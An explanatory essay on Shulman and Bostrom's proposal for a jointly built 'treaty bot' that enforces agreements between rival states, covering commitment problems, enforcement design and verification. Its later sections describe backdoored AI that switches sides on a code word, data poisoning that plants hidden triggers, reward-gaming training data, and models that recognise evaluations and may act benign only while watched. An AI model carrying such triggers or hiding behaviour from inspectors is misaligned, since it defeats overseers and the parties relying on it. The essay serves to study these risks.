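# Carl Shulman's proposal for jointly designed AI that enforces treaties

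## What did Carl Shulman propose, and what problem would it solve?

A treaty bot is an artificial intelligence designed to enforce an agreement. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) uses the term in a long list of tentative theses about how humans might live alongside digital minds. Bostrom and Shulman briefly suggest that two powers that distrust each other could build such a system together, so that each understands it and can check it. States have long had difficulty enforcing agreements with others they distrust, and Shulman had been writing about the AI version of this problem since 2009.

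Carl Shulman researches the risks and economics of advanced AI. He keeps a low profile, but many people in the field trace their ideas to him. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him in June 2023 in *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, Shulman was advising Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk. He was also a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre where the philosopher Nick Bostrom worked.

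### The commitment problem

Two states can fail to make a deal that would benefit both because neither can be sure the other will keep it. This is called a commitment problem. For example, both states might prefer that neither builds a dangerous weapon than that both do, but each would have to trust the other to hold back, with no higher court to punish cheating.

Some invented numbers show how much trust such a deal needs. Suppose a state gets 10 points if both sides hold back, 4 if both cheat by racing, 8 if only it cheats, and 0 if only the other side cheats. If the other side cheats with probability p, holding back is worth 10(1 − p) on average and cheating is worth 8(1 − p) + 4p, so holding back is better only if p is below one third.

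If being honest while the other side cheats is worth −16 instead of 0, the threshold drops to one in eleven. The state still prefers an honest deal to cheating an honest partner, but it now has to be more than 90 per cent sure that its partner will be honest. If cheating an honest partner is worth 12 instead of 8, no amount of trust is enough, because the situation is then a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does.

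So a remedy can change p, by letting each side see what the other is doing, or change the payoffs, by making sure that cheating fails. Shulman has discussed both kinds of remedy.

### Why AI makes it worse

Shulman is concerned about the danger of an intelligence explosion, meaning very fast progress that begins when AI automates the work of improving AI. He illustrated the process to Patel with figures from the chip industry. Over the period he cited, the computing that a dollar buys rose about a million-fold, while the labour force needed to keep up the advance rose 18-fold. A million-fold increase is roughly twenty doublings and an 18-fold increase is a little over four, so each doubling of the workforce yielded nearly five doublings of computing. Once AI can do the research instead of people, extra computing adds to the workforce, and each round of improvement supplies more than enough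 labour for the next. Shulman allowed that shortages of other inputs might slow the process.

In *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, Shulman (2009) considered whether states could agree to slow AI development deliberately. He presented the paper at a philosophy and computing conference in July 2009, according to the *Timeline of Carl Shulman publications*. Some writers had called for regulation to buy time for safety. Others had replied that competition between jurisdictions would defeat it, and some of them pointed to the failures of nuclear counter-proliferation. Shulman's paper examines how the AI case differs from the nuclear one. The abstract raises the problem of reaching agreement but does not mention an AI that would solve it.

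He returned to the comparison in a 2011 extended abstract with Stuart Armstrong, and most of the differences they found make agreement harder. One difference is the value of a lead. The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, years apart even though Soviet spies had penetrated the American project and British scientists had worked on it. Shulman and Armstrong argue that a similar gap during an intelligence explosion could leave the laggard many technological generations behind, and that the leader might then be able to disarm even a nuclear-armed rival safely. This outcome is the −16 in the arithmetic above. A country could also fall dangerously far behind more slowly, through differences in economic growth. In their introduction to a later interview, *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, Wiblin and Harris (2024)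 warn that a country that delays could face rivals whose economies have grown ten, a hundred and then a thousand times as large as its own.

Rushing is also dangerous because a powerful AI may not be aligned, meaning that it may not pursue the goals its designers intend. Shulman and Armstrong point out that many systems could look benevolent while they are weak and being tested, then do great harm once they are strong. They think developers could very probably avoid this with enough time and care, but a race takes that time away. For instance, more computing power speeds up progress, but it also lets AI systems run too fast, or in too many copies, for people to supervise them in detail. The winner gets most of the benefits while the whole world bears the risk of an accident, and the states most optimistic about the risk are the most likely to take the lead.

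Another problem is verification, which means checking that a party does what it agreed to do, or that an AI is what its makers claim. A bomb programme needs rare materials and large specialised plants. AI research, Shulman and Armstrong wrote, needs only skilled people and computers, so inspectors would have to monitor scientists and machines throughout every member state. Shulman himself remarked in 2023 that there are only so many giant server farms and that they can be identified, which weakens this point a little. But an inspector who finds a server farm still cannot tell what its computers are doing, and the same machines serve commerce and the military. *Dual Use Deception*, an article on arms control, argues that in general, the harder it is to tell a weapon from its civilian counterpart, the more monitoring states need to detect a violation.

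Late detection may also be useless. Other states can punish a violation of a nuclear agreement after they discover it, but a state that has secretly carried out an intelligence explosion might be strong enough to withstand any sanction.

Shulman and Armstrong do not conclude that agreement is hopeless, since states also have more to gain from controlling AI than they had from controlling nuclear weapons. They suggest that if early AI systems cause no catastrophe but give some powers a decisive advantage, those powers might use the systems to enforce safety rules from then on, giving everyone a chance to "go slow" on the later steps. This two-sentence suggestion is closer to a treaty bot than anything in the 2009 abstract.

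This is enforcement by AI, but it is hardly a treaty. It removes the commitment problem much as conquest does, by leaving only one side whose commitments matter. It also does nothing to reduce the incentive to race, because the winner gets to enforce the rules.

### Slowing down together

Twelve years later, Shulman made a case for cooperation that needs no enforcer. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, the second half of the 2023 interview, Patel asked him how AI might help solve coordination problems between nations, and Shulman talked mostly about evidence and time.

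Shulman said an intelligence explosion might take only a few months if nobody slowed it down. If stretching it to one, two or three years would avert a 10 per cent risk of disaster, he thought the extra time was clearly worth taking, and he saw no reason except competition to go faster. But governments may fail to notice a real risk, or may disagree about its size. Climate scientists, for example, took decades to reach a firm consensus, and the response has still been less than it should be.

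That is why he was so keen on experiments that measure the risk in advance. Researchers might catch AI systems gaming their reward signals, or set up situations in which a seemingly friendly system stops being friendly. They might even learn to detect a takeover plan in a model's internal workings. Such evidence gives each government a reason to slow down and a reason to expect its rival to do the same, since each can see the other's situation even though it can't see the other's intentions. The evidence therefore lowers the payoff from racing, and p falls with it.

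Shulman also saw how success could undermine the arrangement. As safety measures improve, the apparent risk falls to 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent, and people round it to zero. A party that resumes racing whenever the risk falls below its own threshold then becomes a problem for everyone else. But he said the delay would also give states time to make their work transparent to each other, and they would face a series of decisions instead of only one. Each could then play tit for tat, cooperating as long as the other side does and responding to a breach with one of its own.

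Tit for tat works only if there is a next round, though. A cheat who secretly gains a decisive lead ends the game, which was the danger described in the 2011 abstract. Shulman did not solve this problem in his conversation with Patel, and he did not mention a treaty bot when he discussed coordination there. Earlier in the interview, Patel had asked whether AI could provide tools for alliances or for verifying what other parties intend. Shulman replied that this could happen in a number of ways, but he set the question aside because hostile AI had already subverted every system in the world in the scenario they were discussing. The exchange shows that an AI can help rivals trust each other only if somebody has solved alignment first, and this condition applies to everything that follows.

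Shulman's views on a pause in AI development fit the same pattern. In 2024, he told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that he had not backed the open letter calling for a six-month pause, partly because a voluntary pause gives influence to whoever declines to join it. He thought a binding agreement backed by all the great powers would be much more suitable, and that the best outcome might be an international deal to regulate the pace of progress at its most dangerous point.

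### The treaty bot

In the 2023 interview, Shulman also considered digital minds that run a thousand times as fast as human ones. If their societies fell into a major war once every thousand years as they experience time, the humans living alongside them would see a war every year. Shulman told Patel that people who neglect a danger fifty years away would attend to one that might arrive this year, and that a permanent ban on war or on weapons of mass destruction would then look much more attractive. Bostrom and Shulman similarly write that human security in such a world requires an "ultra-stable peace".

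They suggest that AI could make a peace that stable, because it "may enable extremely stable institutions". People could engineer it to enforce permanent treaties, constitutions and laws. Digital minds can be copied exactly, so a commitment need not fade as one generation of enforcers replaces another. Their examples of what such minds might uphold are minority rights, tyrannical rule and the renunciation of war, since the technique would work as well for a despot as for countries making peace.

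Joint construction is "one way" for two mutually distrustful parties to have confidence in the machine. They would build it together and make it transparent and understandable to both. Bostrom and Shulman note that this fails if one party can hide something that the other cannot find, and they offer a second procedure in which the weaker party designs the machine. They also expect an enforcement bot to be easier to set up for internal use within a government or company, which can rely on trust in its developers, than between rival powers.

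Bostrom and Shulman later extend the idea to agreements that depend on judgement, which lawyers struggle to write down. An example would be a promise to test AI systems "adequately" before release. They think a treaty bot could embody complex agreements of this sort, and could also support contracts under which parties take account of how they harm or benefit others, for example through pollution or innovation. More deals would become possible, but the parties would still have to settle who gets what, and AI seems to them more useful for enforcing agreements than for reaching them.

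A jointly built treaty bot would belong to both sides before either had won, whereas the enforcer in the 2011 suggestion belonged to whoever had already won. The bot would change the payoffs by making a breach fail, while shared evidence and transparency mainly change p.

However, a treaty bot might not be available until the race is well under way. Bostrom and Shulman say that for many applications it would have to be at least as capable as a human across the board. Shulman told Patel that AI of that level is already "deep, deep into an intelligence explosion", which has to start with weaker AI. If both statements are right, rivals would first have to slow down by ordinary means, with inspections and tit for tat, to have time to build a treaty bot that capable.

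### Whose idea is it?

"Shulman's proposal" is a convenient label, since the term and the suggestion of joint construction come from a work he wrote with Bostrom, and nothing in it attributes those lines to either of them individually. The first draft dates from 2020. The wording reported above is from version 1.21, from 2023, which is listed as forthcoming in the *Cambridge Journal of Law, Politics, and Art* in 2025. Bostrom and Shulman raise joint construction only as a possibility. They put all their theses forward "very tentatively" and say that they are not ready to endorse them officially.

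Some related ideas are more clearly his. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) considered software copies of human minds that form groups and will sacrifice themselves for the group. He argued that such groups might override human values, but might also make global coordination problems easier to solve. A footnote in *Propositions* cites 2010 work by Shulman and a book by the economist Robin Hanson for the idea of a digital inspector that searches a private computer, reports any crime and then discards its memory of everything else.

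The closest Shulman comes to this proposal in his own spoken words is in the second part of his 80,000 Hours interview, published in July 2024. The host, Robert Wiblin, asked how hostile governments could come to trust the same AI adviser. In his reply, Shulman moved on to AI developed "under international auspices", which is meant to reflect an agreement between several states. He said one would want to be sure that such an AI respects the terms of that agreement and does not "betray the larger project on behalf of any member state". He did not say that the AI would also make the member states obey the agreement. He raised the case as one reason among several to fund research on detecting hidden loyalties in AI systems.

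This remark and the lines in *Propositions* can fairly be read together as a fuller idea, in which rival powers write the terms of their agreement into an AI's goals so that neither has to trust the other to keep it. Shulman does not set it out in that form in either place.

Other writers have proposed related schemes that are easy to confuse with Shulman's. *Treaty-Following AI*, an AI law article, proposes that each state's own AI agents follow its instructions unless doing so would breach a designated treaty. States would not build a common enforcer under that plan. *Freeing Thucydides*, a LessWrong post, proposes that the AI systems each leader already relies on negotiate the deals and perhaps enforce them too. It also requires less trust than joint construction aims for, because the agreement only has to be better than the alternative, which might be a preemptive war or falling hopelessly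 behind within months.

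## How would a jointly built AI make a treaty enforce itself?

An agreement is self-enforcing if each party does better by keeping it than by breaking it, even without an outside authority. Bostrom and Shulman think a treaty bot could make an ordinary treaty self-enforcing, but they give the idea only a few lines. At a minimum, the states would have to negotiate terms, turn them into goals and rules, build and check the AI, give it access and power, and protect it from tampering. Bostrom and Shulman describe only the building and checking in any detail. Shulman's other work covers some of the other steps, and the rest have to be reconstructed.

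### From a treaty to a working enforcer

Two states might want to agree that neither will train a very large AI model before adequately testing its previous one. They would first have to settle what counts as very large, what happens after a breach, and how they can amend the terms. Bostrom and Shulman take this step for granted.

Next, somebody has to translate the terms into something an AI will act on. Bostrom and Shulman write that a treaty bot could embody an agreement but don't explain how, so this step is a reconstruction. The terms could become rules about actions ("start no training run above this size") or goals about outcomes ("keep untested AI out of both countries"). Shulman discussed the difference on the Dwarkesh Podcast in connection with partly aligned AI. He said it is easy to see whether someone has broken a rule about a particular action, while a goal about how society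 turns out depends on many complicated channels and gives little immediate feedback. Rules should therefore be easier to train and check, but they are also easier to dodge, for example with two training runs that each fall just below the limit. A bot would probably need rules for routine cases and some grasp of the treaty's purpose for the others.

Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the parties either build the bot together or have the less sophisticated party design it and the more sophisticated party inspect it. The second option makes sense because a party that is bad at finding hidden functions has less to fear from a bot it designed itself. It fails if that party cannot design a capable enough bot.

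The proposal does not specify what the bot could observe or what means it would have to enforce the treaty. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a different paper that Shulman co-wrote with Finnveden and Riedel, speculatively suggests that parties with serious disagreements could design AI systems that embody a compromise and then empower the systems to enforce it, "e.g. with appropriate military capabilities". In the example, the bot might need sensors in large data centres, records of what the computers are doing, and perhaps a switch that cuts the power.

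Finally, the AI must be protected from tampering. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that automated armies should refuse illegal orders, such as an order to overthrow democracy, but that this is useless if they "will not defend themselves from just being reprogrammed". He was talking about a country's own constitution, so applying the point to treaties is an inference. It is a small one, because a state that cannot order the AI to ignore violations has an obvious reason to reprogram it. The AI would also have to distinguish tampering from a lawful amendment, perhaps by accepting changes only when both states approve them.

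### Reporting a breach and stopping one

An enforcer could do much less than this and still be useful. The digital inspector in *Propositions* only searches a computer, reports any evidence of a crime, and forgets everything else. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that its source code might be open, so that everyone could check how it works. They have privately owned computers in mind, but a similar inspector could help with treaties. *Treaty-Following AI* points out that intrusive monitoring tends to expose secrets, which has undercut arms control agreements in the past.

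However, an AI that only reports violations leaves the response to the states. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that a ban on automated armies, as with nuclear weapons, needs a system in which "any attempt to break that arrangement is itself stopped".

A small calculation shows when the difference matters. Suppose that cheating gains a state g if nobody detects it and costs the state L if somebody does, compared with complying. If the chance of detection is q, cheating is worth (1 − q)g − qL on average. Complying is better when this is negative, which happens when

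q > g/(g + L).

With g = 10 and L = 10, the threshold is 50 per cent, so an inspector that catches slightly more than half of all breaches is good enough.

A state that cheats successfully might end up beyond punishment, for example after a secret intelligence explosion. If L then falls to 1, the threshold rises to 91 per cent. A reporting AI would have to catch nearly every breach, and its reports would still have little effect.

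An enforcer that can stop breaches lowers g instead. If it controls all the large data centres, a cheat can use only small ones, and even an undetected breach gains little. With g = 1 and L = 10, the threshold is only 9 per cent. If punishment is also useless, so that L = 1 as well, the threshold is 50 per cent. This is the same as when both were 10, so the ability to block breaches can make up for losing the ability to punish them.

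These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that governments weigh average outcomes and know their chances of getting caught. But for any numbers, the threshold rises as g increases and falls as L increases. An AI that only reports violations would probably be enough for a treaty on pollution, where a cheat gains little and cannot escape retaliation. It might not be enough for a treaty on AI development, and in that case the states would have to accept an AI with real power over them.

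### One enforcer or many copies

That machine could be a single enforcer overseeing both states, or a set of identical copies inside each state's own forces. Bostrom and Shulman do not choose between these designs, but they note that copies of an AI share the same motives, provided its goals are "non-indexical", meaning that they do not depend on who or where the AI is. Copies of a soldier devoted to the treaty would not fight each other if they served in opposing armies, unlike copies of a soldier devoted to "my own side".

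A single enforcer would need enough strength to overrule either state, at least on the matter it guards, while copies of the AI in each state's own army would require no new force. Shulman observed on the Dwarkesh Podcast that governments have always had to recruit soldiers and police from some part of the population and keep them loyal. He thinks the power to set the loyalties of armed AIs and robots could change this completely. If both armies consisted of machines with the treaty built in, a leader who ordered a breach would have nobody to carry it out.

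But each copy would run on hardware that one state controls. Suppose state A removes the treaty commitment from its copies while state B's copies keep it. B's own forces would still hold B to the treaty, leaving B at a disadvantage. The treaty would have to release B's copies from their commitment once A had cheated. They could respond only if something detected the cheating, so the states would still need monitoring.

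*AGI and Lock-in* tentatively favours a mixed design for institutions with very complex goals, in which a central source interprets the goals and many other systems try to follow its interpretation. If each system interpreted the goals for itself, their interpretations could diverge and bring them into conflict. A lone central interpreter would be a single point of failure, so there could be several, which would resolve their disagreements before any system acted. For two rival states, this would mean sharing the interpreters and having AI systems in both armies that try to follow them.

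### Deals that turn on judgement

Inspectors can count missiles, but deciding whether a test was adequate requires judgement. States often avoid promises that depend on such judgements because each side expects the other to interpret them in its own favour. Bostrom and Shulman think that neutral AI arbitration of factual disputes could help with treaties that currently lack a clear standard for what counts as a breach. A treaty bot could go further and apply the judgement itself.

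An AI might enforce a treaty better than a contract could because it can store much more information about what the negotiators meant. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman contrast it with the Bible, whose authors wrote too little for anyone to work out what they would have thought about dilemmas that new technology creates. An AI could spend a long time with the negotiators, learning how they would handle a wide variety of edge cases. It could also store enough information about them to predict their views on cases nobody had raised.

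The states could also test the treaty bot's judgement before they signed. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests something similar for states' own agents, which governments could stress-test until both sides found their interpretations acceptable, even without knowing exactly how the agents reasoned. Two states could give a treaty bot thousands of imaginary disputes, more than any human judge would have time to hear. In the testing example, they might discover that it accepts a safety test written by the same team that built the model, and then decide whether they had meant to allow that. Each side would also learn how it could exploit the rulings, so the bot would still need to understand the purpose of the treaty as well as its own past answers.

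### How long could it last?

A treaty bot that works at first could still fail later. Its data could decay, its reading of the treaty could shift, or somebody could destroy it. *AGI and Lock-in* examines whether AI could keep an institution stable despite all of these dangers. The paper calls a feature of the future "locked in" once there is much less uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run. One of the paper's example goals is enforcing a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction.

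Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is available, meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They do not assume superhuman intelligence. Their claims are about what well-resourced builders could achieve, not what people are likely to do, and they allow that the necessary AI might take some time to develop after the first AGI.

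The easiest part is preserving the specification, the record of what the institution is for. Computers make random errors, but keeping extra copies can make these extremely rare. If each copy of a stored digit has a 1 per cent chance of corruption, a majority vote among three copies goes wrong about 3 times in 10,000, and a vote among five about once in 100,000. This works only if the copies fail independently, so the institution would keep them far enough apart that a single earthquake could not damage them all.

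Making sure the institution keeps carrying out its original intentions is harder, because an enforcer has to learn about new technologies and situations, and learning might change its values even if the hardware works perfectly. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest storing the original AI and starting a fresh copy whenever a hard case comes up. Suppose somebody invents a way of building powerful AI that the negotiators never considered, and the states disagree about whether it counts as training. Several fresh copies could hear the evidence in different orders. If their verdicts depended on the order, something irrelevant would be influencing them. Everyday systems could be reset often to a well-tested state, and those that need long memories could work under supervisors able to block anything catastrophic. If the copies judging a case still disagreed, the institution could pick an imperfect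 but safe option.

To prevent disruption from outside, the institution would spread copies of everything it needs around the world. It would also watch other people closely enough to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival power. Cybersecurity is the main uncertainty, because a single hack might do worldwide damage when power is so centralised.

The paper concludes that such an institution could last for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. It expresses the most confidence about millions of years on Earth, since an institution could survive that long even by halting all progress. It presents the arguments about storage and defence as solid, but expresses less certainty about faithful execution because not every source of drift can be ruled out.

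These figures don't apply to every treaty bot. The argument depends on the institution having "uncontested military and economic dominance", which it might get if most of the world's major powers agreed to set it up and arm it. Two rivals that sign a treaty on AI testing and keep their own armies have not given the bot that dominance, and either army might be able to destroy it. According to the paper, dominance also makes alignment easier, because a dominant institution can ban competing AI and then rely on systems that are slow, take a lot of work to check and are no smarter than people. A treaty bot between armed rivals would have to keep up with whatever they built next.

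Limited stability suits a treaty better than permanent stability. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that an institution could start with enough stability for a few decades and add more later. It could also resist all changes except those its founders endorse, such as the results of a vote. Two states could build a bot that resists tampering by either one but accepts amendments that both approve.

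### The states still have to agree

None of this helps two states that cannot agree on terms, and Bostrom and Shulman are less sure that AI can do much about that. It could reduce bias, such as when military rivals overestimate their own strength and end up in a war that does more damage than either expected. An AI that both rivals trusted might bring their estimates closer together.

But well-informed states can also fail to agree. Suppose a treaty would create 10 points of benefit. Both sides would do better with an even split or a 9 to 1 split than with no deal, and a treaty bot would enforce either. Each side therefore has a reason to threaten to walk away unless it gets 9 points, and if neither backs down, both get nothing. Bostrom and Shulman think AI could discourage such tactics by making commitments credible, but they do not claim it would eliminate them. Strong enforcement might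 even make bargaining harder, because a state that may accept a poor share when it can renegotiate in five years has more reason to hold out when the terms are permanent.

### What if each state's own AI obeyed the treaty?

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes that each government's own AI agents, which carry out instructions with little supervision, refuse to breach a treaty. Before acting, an agent would look for provisions that its plan might violate and reason through the plausible interpretations. If the text was unclear, the agent could consult other international law or the rulings of an arbitration body. It would then estimate the chance that the plan would breach the treaty, and refuse to go ahead if that chance was higher than the treaty allowed.

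This resembles the design with copies inside each army, but the states would not have to build the agents together or place a shared machine above themselves. The training could build on methods that AI companies already use, in which a written constitution or specification guides how a model behaves. Rivals would, by contrast, have to build a treaty bot together, or at least let one side inspect the other's design, and then give the bot access to their territory. A bot meant to stop breaches would also need power over human officials, who could otherwise break the treaty without help from AI.

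Treaty-following AI has to cover every agent that could do the forbidden work, because a government might otherwise pass the job to a different department or a private company. A treaty bot that watches the data centres, by contrast, can detect an illegal training run no matter who ordered it.

The agents may also interpret the treaty differently. *Treaty-Following AI* anticipates that governments will want their agents to favour their own side when the law allows more than one reading, and suggests that states might tolerate small differences. It also recommends treating an agent's conduct as that of the state that deploys it, partly so that a clever agent cannot conclude that the treaty does not apply to it. A shared treaty bot would give both states the same reading and would not act for either.

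Treaty-following agents reduce g, the gain from cheating, only while they remain in place. A state that secretly replaced them with ordinary agents would recover the whole gain, and the other side's agents could not stop it. Each government would therefore need continuing proof that all of its rival's agents, of which there might be millions, still follow the treaty. Governments would have far less to check with a single treaty bot, but an undetected flaw in it could undo the whole treaty.

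## How could rivals know that the AI will keep to the bargain?

Before a state can rely on a treaty bot, the builders must be able to give it the agreed goals (alignment), and each party must be able to confirm that they did (verification). Bostrom and Shulman point out that even if an AI is trustworthy, people would have trouble verifying this, especially if the AI is capable of sophisticated strategic thinking. Such an AI could work out what its inspectors hope to hear, and it might give the same answers whether it meant to keep the treaty or break it.

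Progress on alignment alone could make distrust worse. While nobody can align an advanced AI, both states face the same danger and have the same reason to wait. But if one state learns how and the other cannot check its work, the first state can build an AI that is reliably loyal to that state.

### Who builds it and who inspects it

Bostrom and Shulman acknowledge that joint construction fails if either party cannot detect subtle "Trojan horses" or vulnerabilities that the other introduces. A Trojan horse of this kind, usually called a backdoor, is hidden behaviour triggered by a secret signal or condition. For example, the AI might faithfully enforce a limit on AI training for years, then ignore one state's violations after receiving a certain string of digits. A vulnerability is a weakness that somebody can exploit later, and it can look like an honest mistake, so finding one doesn't prove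 bad faith.

The weaker party could instead design the bot and let the stronger party inspect it, but this works only if the weaker party can design a capable enough bot. This arrangement has another weakness, which Bostrom and Shulman don't mention. The stronger party might find an accidental flaw, say nothing, and accept the bot in order to exploit the flaw later.

The weaker party therefore has to be good at inspection in one case and at design in the other, and both become harder as the gap between the parties widens. The gap between the United States and China is wide, at least in computing power. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that one of China's largest AI data centres has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that serves as a common unit. That is about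 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate could be as low as 36,000 chips or as high as 141,000, but even the highest figure is only about an eighth of Colossus 2. One site could be unrepresentative, but the gap in chip production is also large. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce roughly 25 times less computing power than Nvidia.

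If both sites used their chips equally well, a training run that took Colossus 2 three months would take the Chinese site about three and a half years. That delay could rule out letting the weaker side design a bot with human-level abilities. The delay matters less for joint construction, because inspecting an AI depends more on skill and probably takes much less computing than training one. The weaker side could also train its own design on the stronger side's machines, but it would then have to trust those machines.

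### How much doubt can a state accept?

Suppose a state assigns 100 points to a treaty that both sides keep, 60 to no treaty, and 0 to a treaty whose enforcer secretly works for the other side. If c is the chance that the enforcer is compromised, signing is worth 100(1 − c) points on average, which is more than 60 as long as c is below 40 per cent. The state can therefore sign even if it has considerable doubts about the enforcer.

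Betrayal by an enforcer with real military power could be much worse than having no treaty. If it is worth −1,000, signing is worth 100(1 − c) − 1,000c, and the state should sign only if c is below about 3.6 per cent. In general, if a kept deal is worth K, no deal N and betrayal B, the state should sign when

c < (K − N)/(K − B).

The formula also shows why a state might accept a riskier bot when its alternative to a treaty is worse. If the state values a race without the treaty at −200 instead of 60, the threshold rises from 3.6 per cent to 27 per cent. Giving the bot less power also raises the threshold, because a compromised bot that only reports violations can do less damage than one that commands weapons.

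A state can lower c by inspecting the bot, but a clean result is only as good as the inspection. Say the state initially believes there is a 20 per cent chance that its rival planted a backdoor. If its inspectors would catch a fraction d of all such backdoors and they find nothing, the remaining chance is

0.2(1 − d) / (0.2(1 − d) + 0.8).

To get this below 3.6 per cent, the inspectors must catch about 85 per cent of backdoors. If the state initially thinks a backdoor is as likely as not, they must catch about 96 per cent. All these values are invented, but they give a way to judge real methods of inspection. d is very hard to measure, because nobody can count the backdoors that inspectors have missed. Inspectors can practise on backdoors that their colleagues have planted, but a rival may be more inventive.

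### Shulman's account of auditing

Shulman discussed this problem in his 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, mainly when talking about AI advisers that two hostile governments might both want to trust. He thinks it would be relatively easy to solve in a technologically mature world, where each government could train its own AI from textbook knowledge. It would be harder early on, when one country or company is well ahead. The side that is behind could then do little to assess the leader's AI independently. The leader may also refuse to hand over the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves, because they give it much of its bargaining power.

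Joint construction would not completely avoid this difficulty. Both states would expect to have the treaty bot's weights, so if the bot needs capabilities that only the leading state knows how to produce, sharing it would give those capabilities to the other state.

Even full access to the AI would not let rivals be sure that it will keep to the bargain. Shulman compared the task to Russia or China checking Windows for ways in which the CIA might get into their computers. They could stop trusting the program if they found one, but they could not reliably find them all. The ordinary software that runs an AI has the same problem, and the model itself adds another. Somebody can train a model to behave normally until it meets a special stimulus that would never arise by chance, and then to switch sides. Shulman said governments should worry about this even without a treaty, since a contractor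 could in principle supply the US military with AI that stops working for the military on hearing a code word.

Wiblin suggested that two parties could inspect all the training data and then retrain the model from scratch, to confirm that the data produce the model's weights. Shulman thought this too optimistic. People have deliberately inserted vulnerabilities into open source projects, where anyone can read the code, and he thought even a record of every change and every team meeting might not be enough. But he agreed that more records help, because they give a saboteur more chances to slip up.

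Another approach is to make a backdoor harmless without finding it. Shulman mentioned giving the AI extra training that restricts how it reacts to any hidden impulse, or having several AIs vote. He did not go into detail, but voting could help if the AIs are independent. If three separately built AIs each have a 10 per cent chance of being disloyal, at least two of them will be disloyal only 2.8 per cent of the time, which is below the 3.6 per cent threshold. Using three copies of a single AI would not help, since one password could make them all disloyal. Independence would also be hard to arrange if the same country was ahead in every part of the technology.

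Shulman suggested that a weaker party could get some use out of a stronger AI that it does not trust. Because checking an argument is often easier than finding it, the weaker party's own AI could cross-examine the stronger one under rules that make lies hard to sustain. The stronger AI might have to commit to its hypotheses before an experiment, let cameras record the work and give consistent answers to related questions. In an early test that Shulman cited, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research had the language model GPT-4 try to put backdoors into solutions to programming problems. The researchers tested procedures for getting correct solutions without backdoors, and made some progress but did not stop every backdoor.

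Cross-examination could help show that a proposed design for a treaty bot does what the stronger side claims. It is less helpful against a password, because the AI can answer every question honestly until somebody uses the password. Shulman said only that the method might bridge some of the gap between the parties, perhaps on some critical questions.

### What inspectors can find today

Recent experiments give some support to Shulman's doubts about training data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a small language model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. When they trained a fresh copy of the model on these lists alone, it never answered ordinary questions in German. They then added 100,000 harmless lists written for other users. The model trained on the mixture answered in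 German 72 per cent of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

Clarke and colleagues suggest a simple statistical explanation. The name and the task always appear together in the original 5,000 lists, so the model cannot learn from them which one goes with German. The harmless lists include the task without the name, and the model learns to associate German with the name.

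They found a similar effect with harmful behaviour. The suspect examples showed an AI gaming the tests used to grade its work, after an instruction that invited it to. A model trained on these examples alone gave misaligned answers to 6.7 per cent of unrelated questions when given that instruction. When harmless examples made up 80 per cent of the training set, the rate rose to 15.7 per cent, although it stayed at 4.5 per cent under an ordinary instruction.

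This is a problem for two states that each contribute some of a treaty bot's training data. Each could test the other's contribution on its own and find nothing wrong, because the backdoor would appear only when the two were combined. Retraining from scratch, as Wiblin suggested, would reproduce the backdoor. The states could test the final model, but they would find the backdoor only if they tried the right trigger. Inspectors of the data may also have very few poisoned documents to find. In earlier work that Clarke and colleagues cite, about 250 were enough to plant a backdoor in models of very different sizes, however much clean data surrounded them.

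The experiments used two small language models and a simple image classifier, with data constructed for the purpose, and nobody knows whether the effect would occur in a model powerful enough to enforce a treaty. The German effect vanished in all nine settings where the researchers removed the names from the data. Removing anything that identifies an example's source might therefore help as a defence, but Clarke and colleagues have not tested this.

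Another reason testing a finished model has become less informative is that models often suspect they are being tested. In 96 per cent of runs in a pre-release test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI systems, warns that a model that can deceive and recognise tests might appear benign during an evaluation and behave differently afterwards.

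The 96 per cent figure does not show how often the model's suspicion that it was being tested changed what it did. Anthropic's own audit comes closer to measuring this. The LessWrong writer cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states to look for such an effect. It found that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice in 43 per cent of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. As cheema complains, Anthropic says little about whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, which a state inspecting a treaty bot would need to know.

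Inspectors have some success at finding hidden goals. For *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) interviewed outside experts and examined for UK AISI how AI systems might become harder to audit. In a personal note on that work, Taylor wrote that when people deliberately design an AI with a hidden goal, inspectors can usually find it, for example by examining the model's internal workings. But this applies to goals the AI is aware of, and an AI may be unaware of a backdoor. Taylor also thinks that inspectors may have an easier task today than they will in the future.

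Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that, by December, many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving AI were weakening, some faster than UK AISI had anticipated. In its summary of the findings, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), UK AISI says that alignment is not solved.

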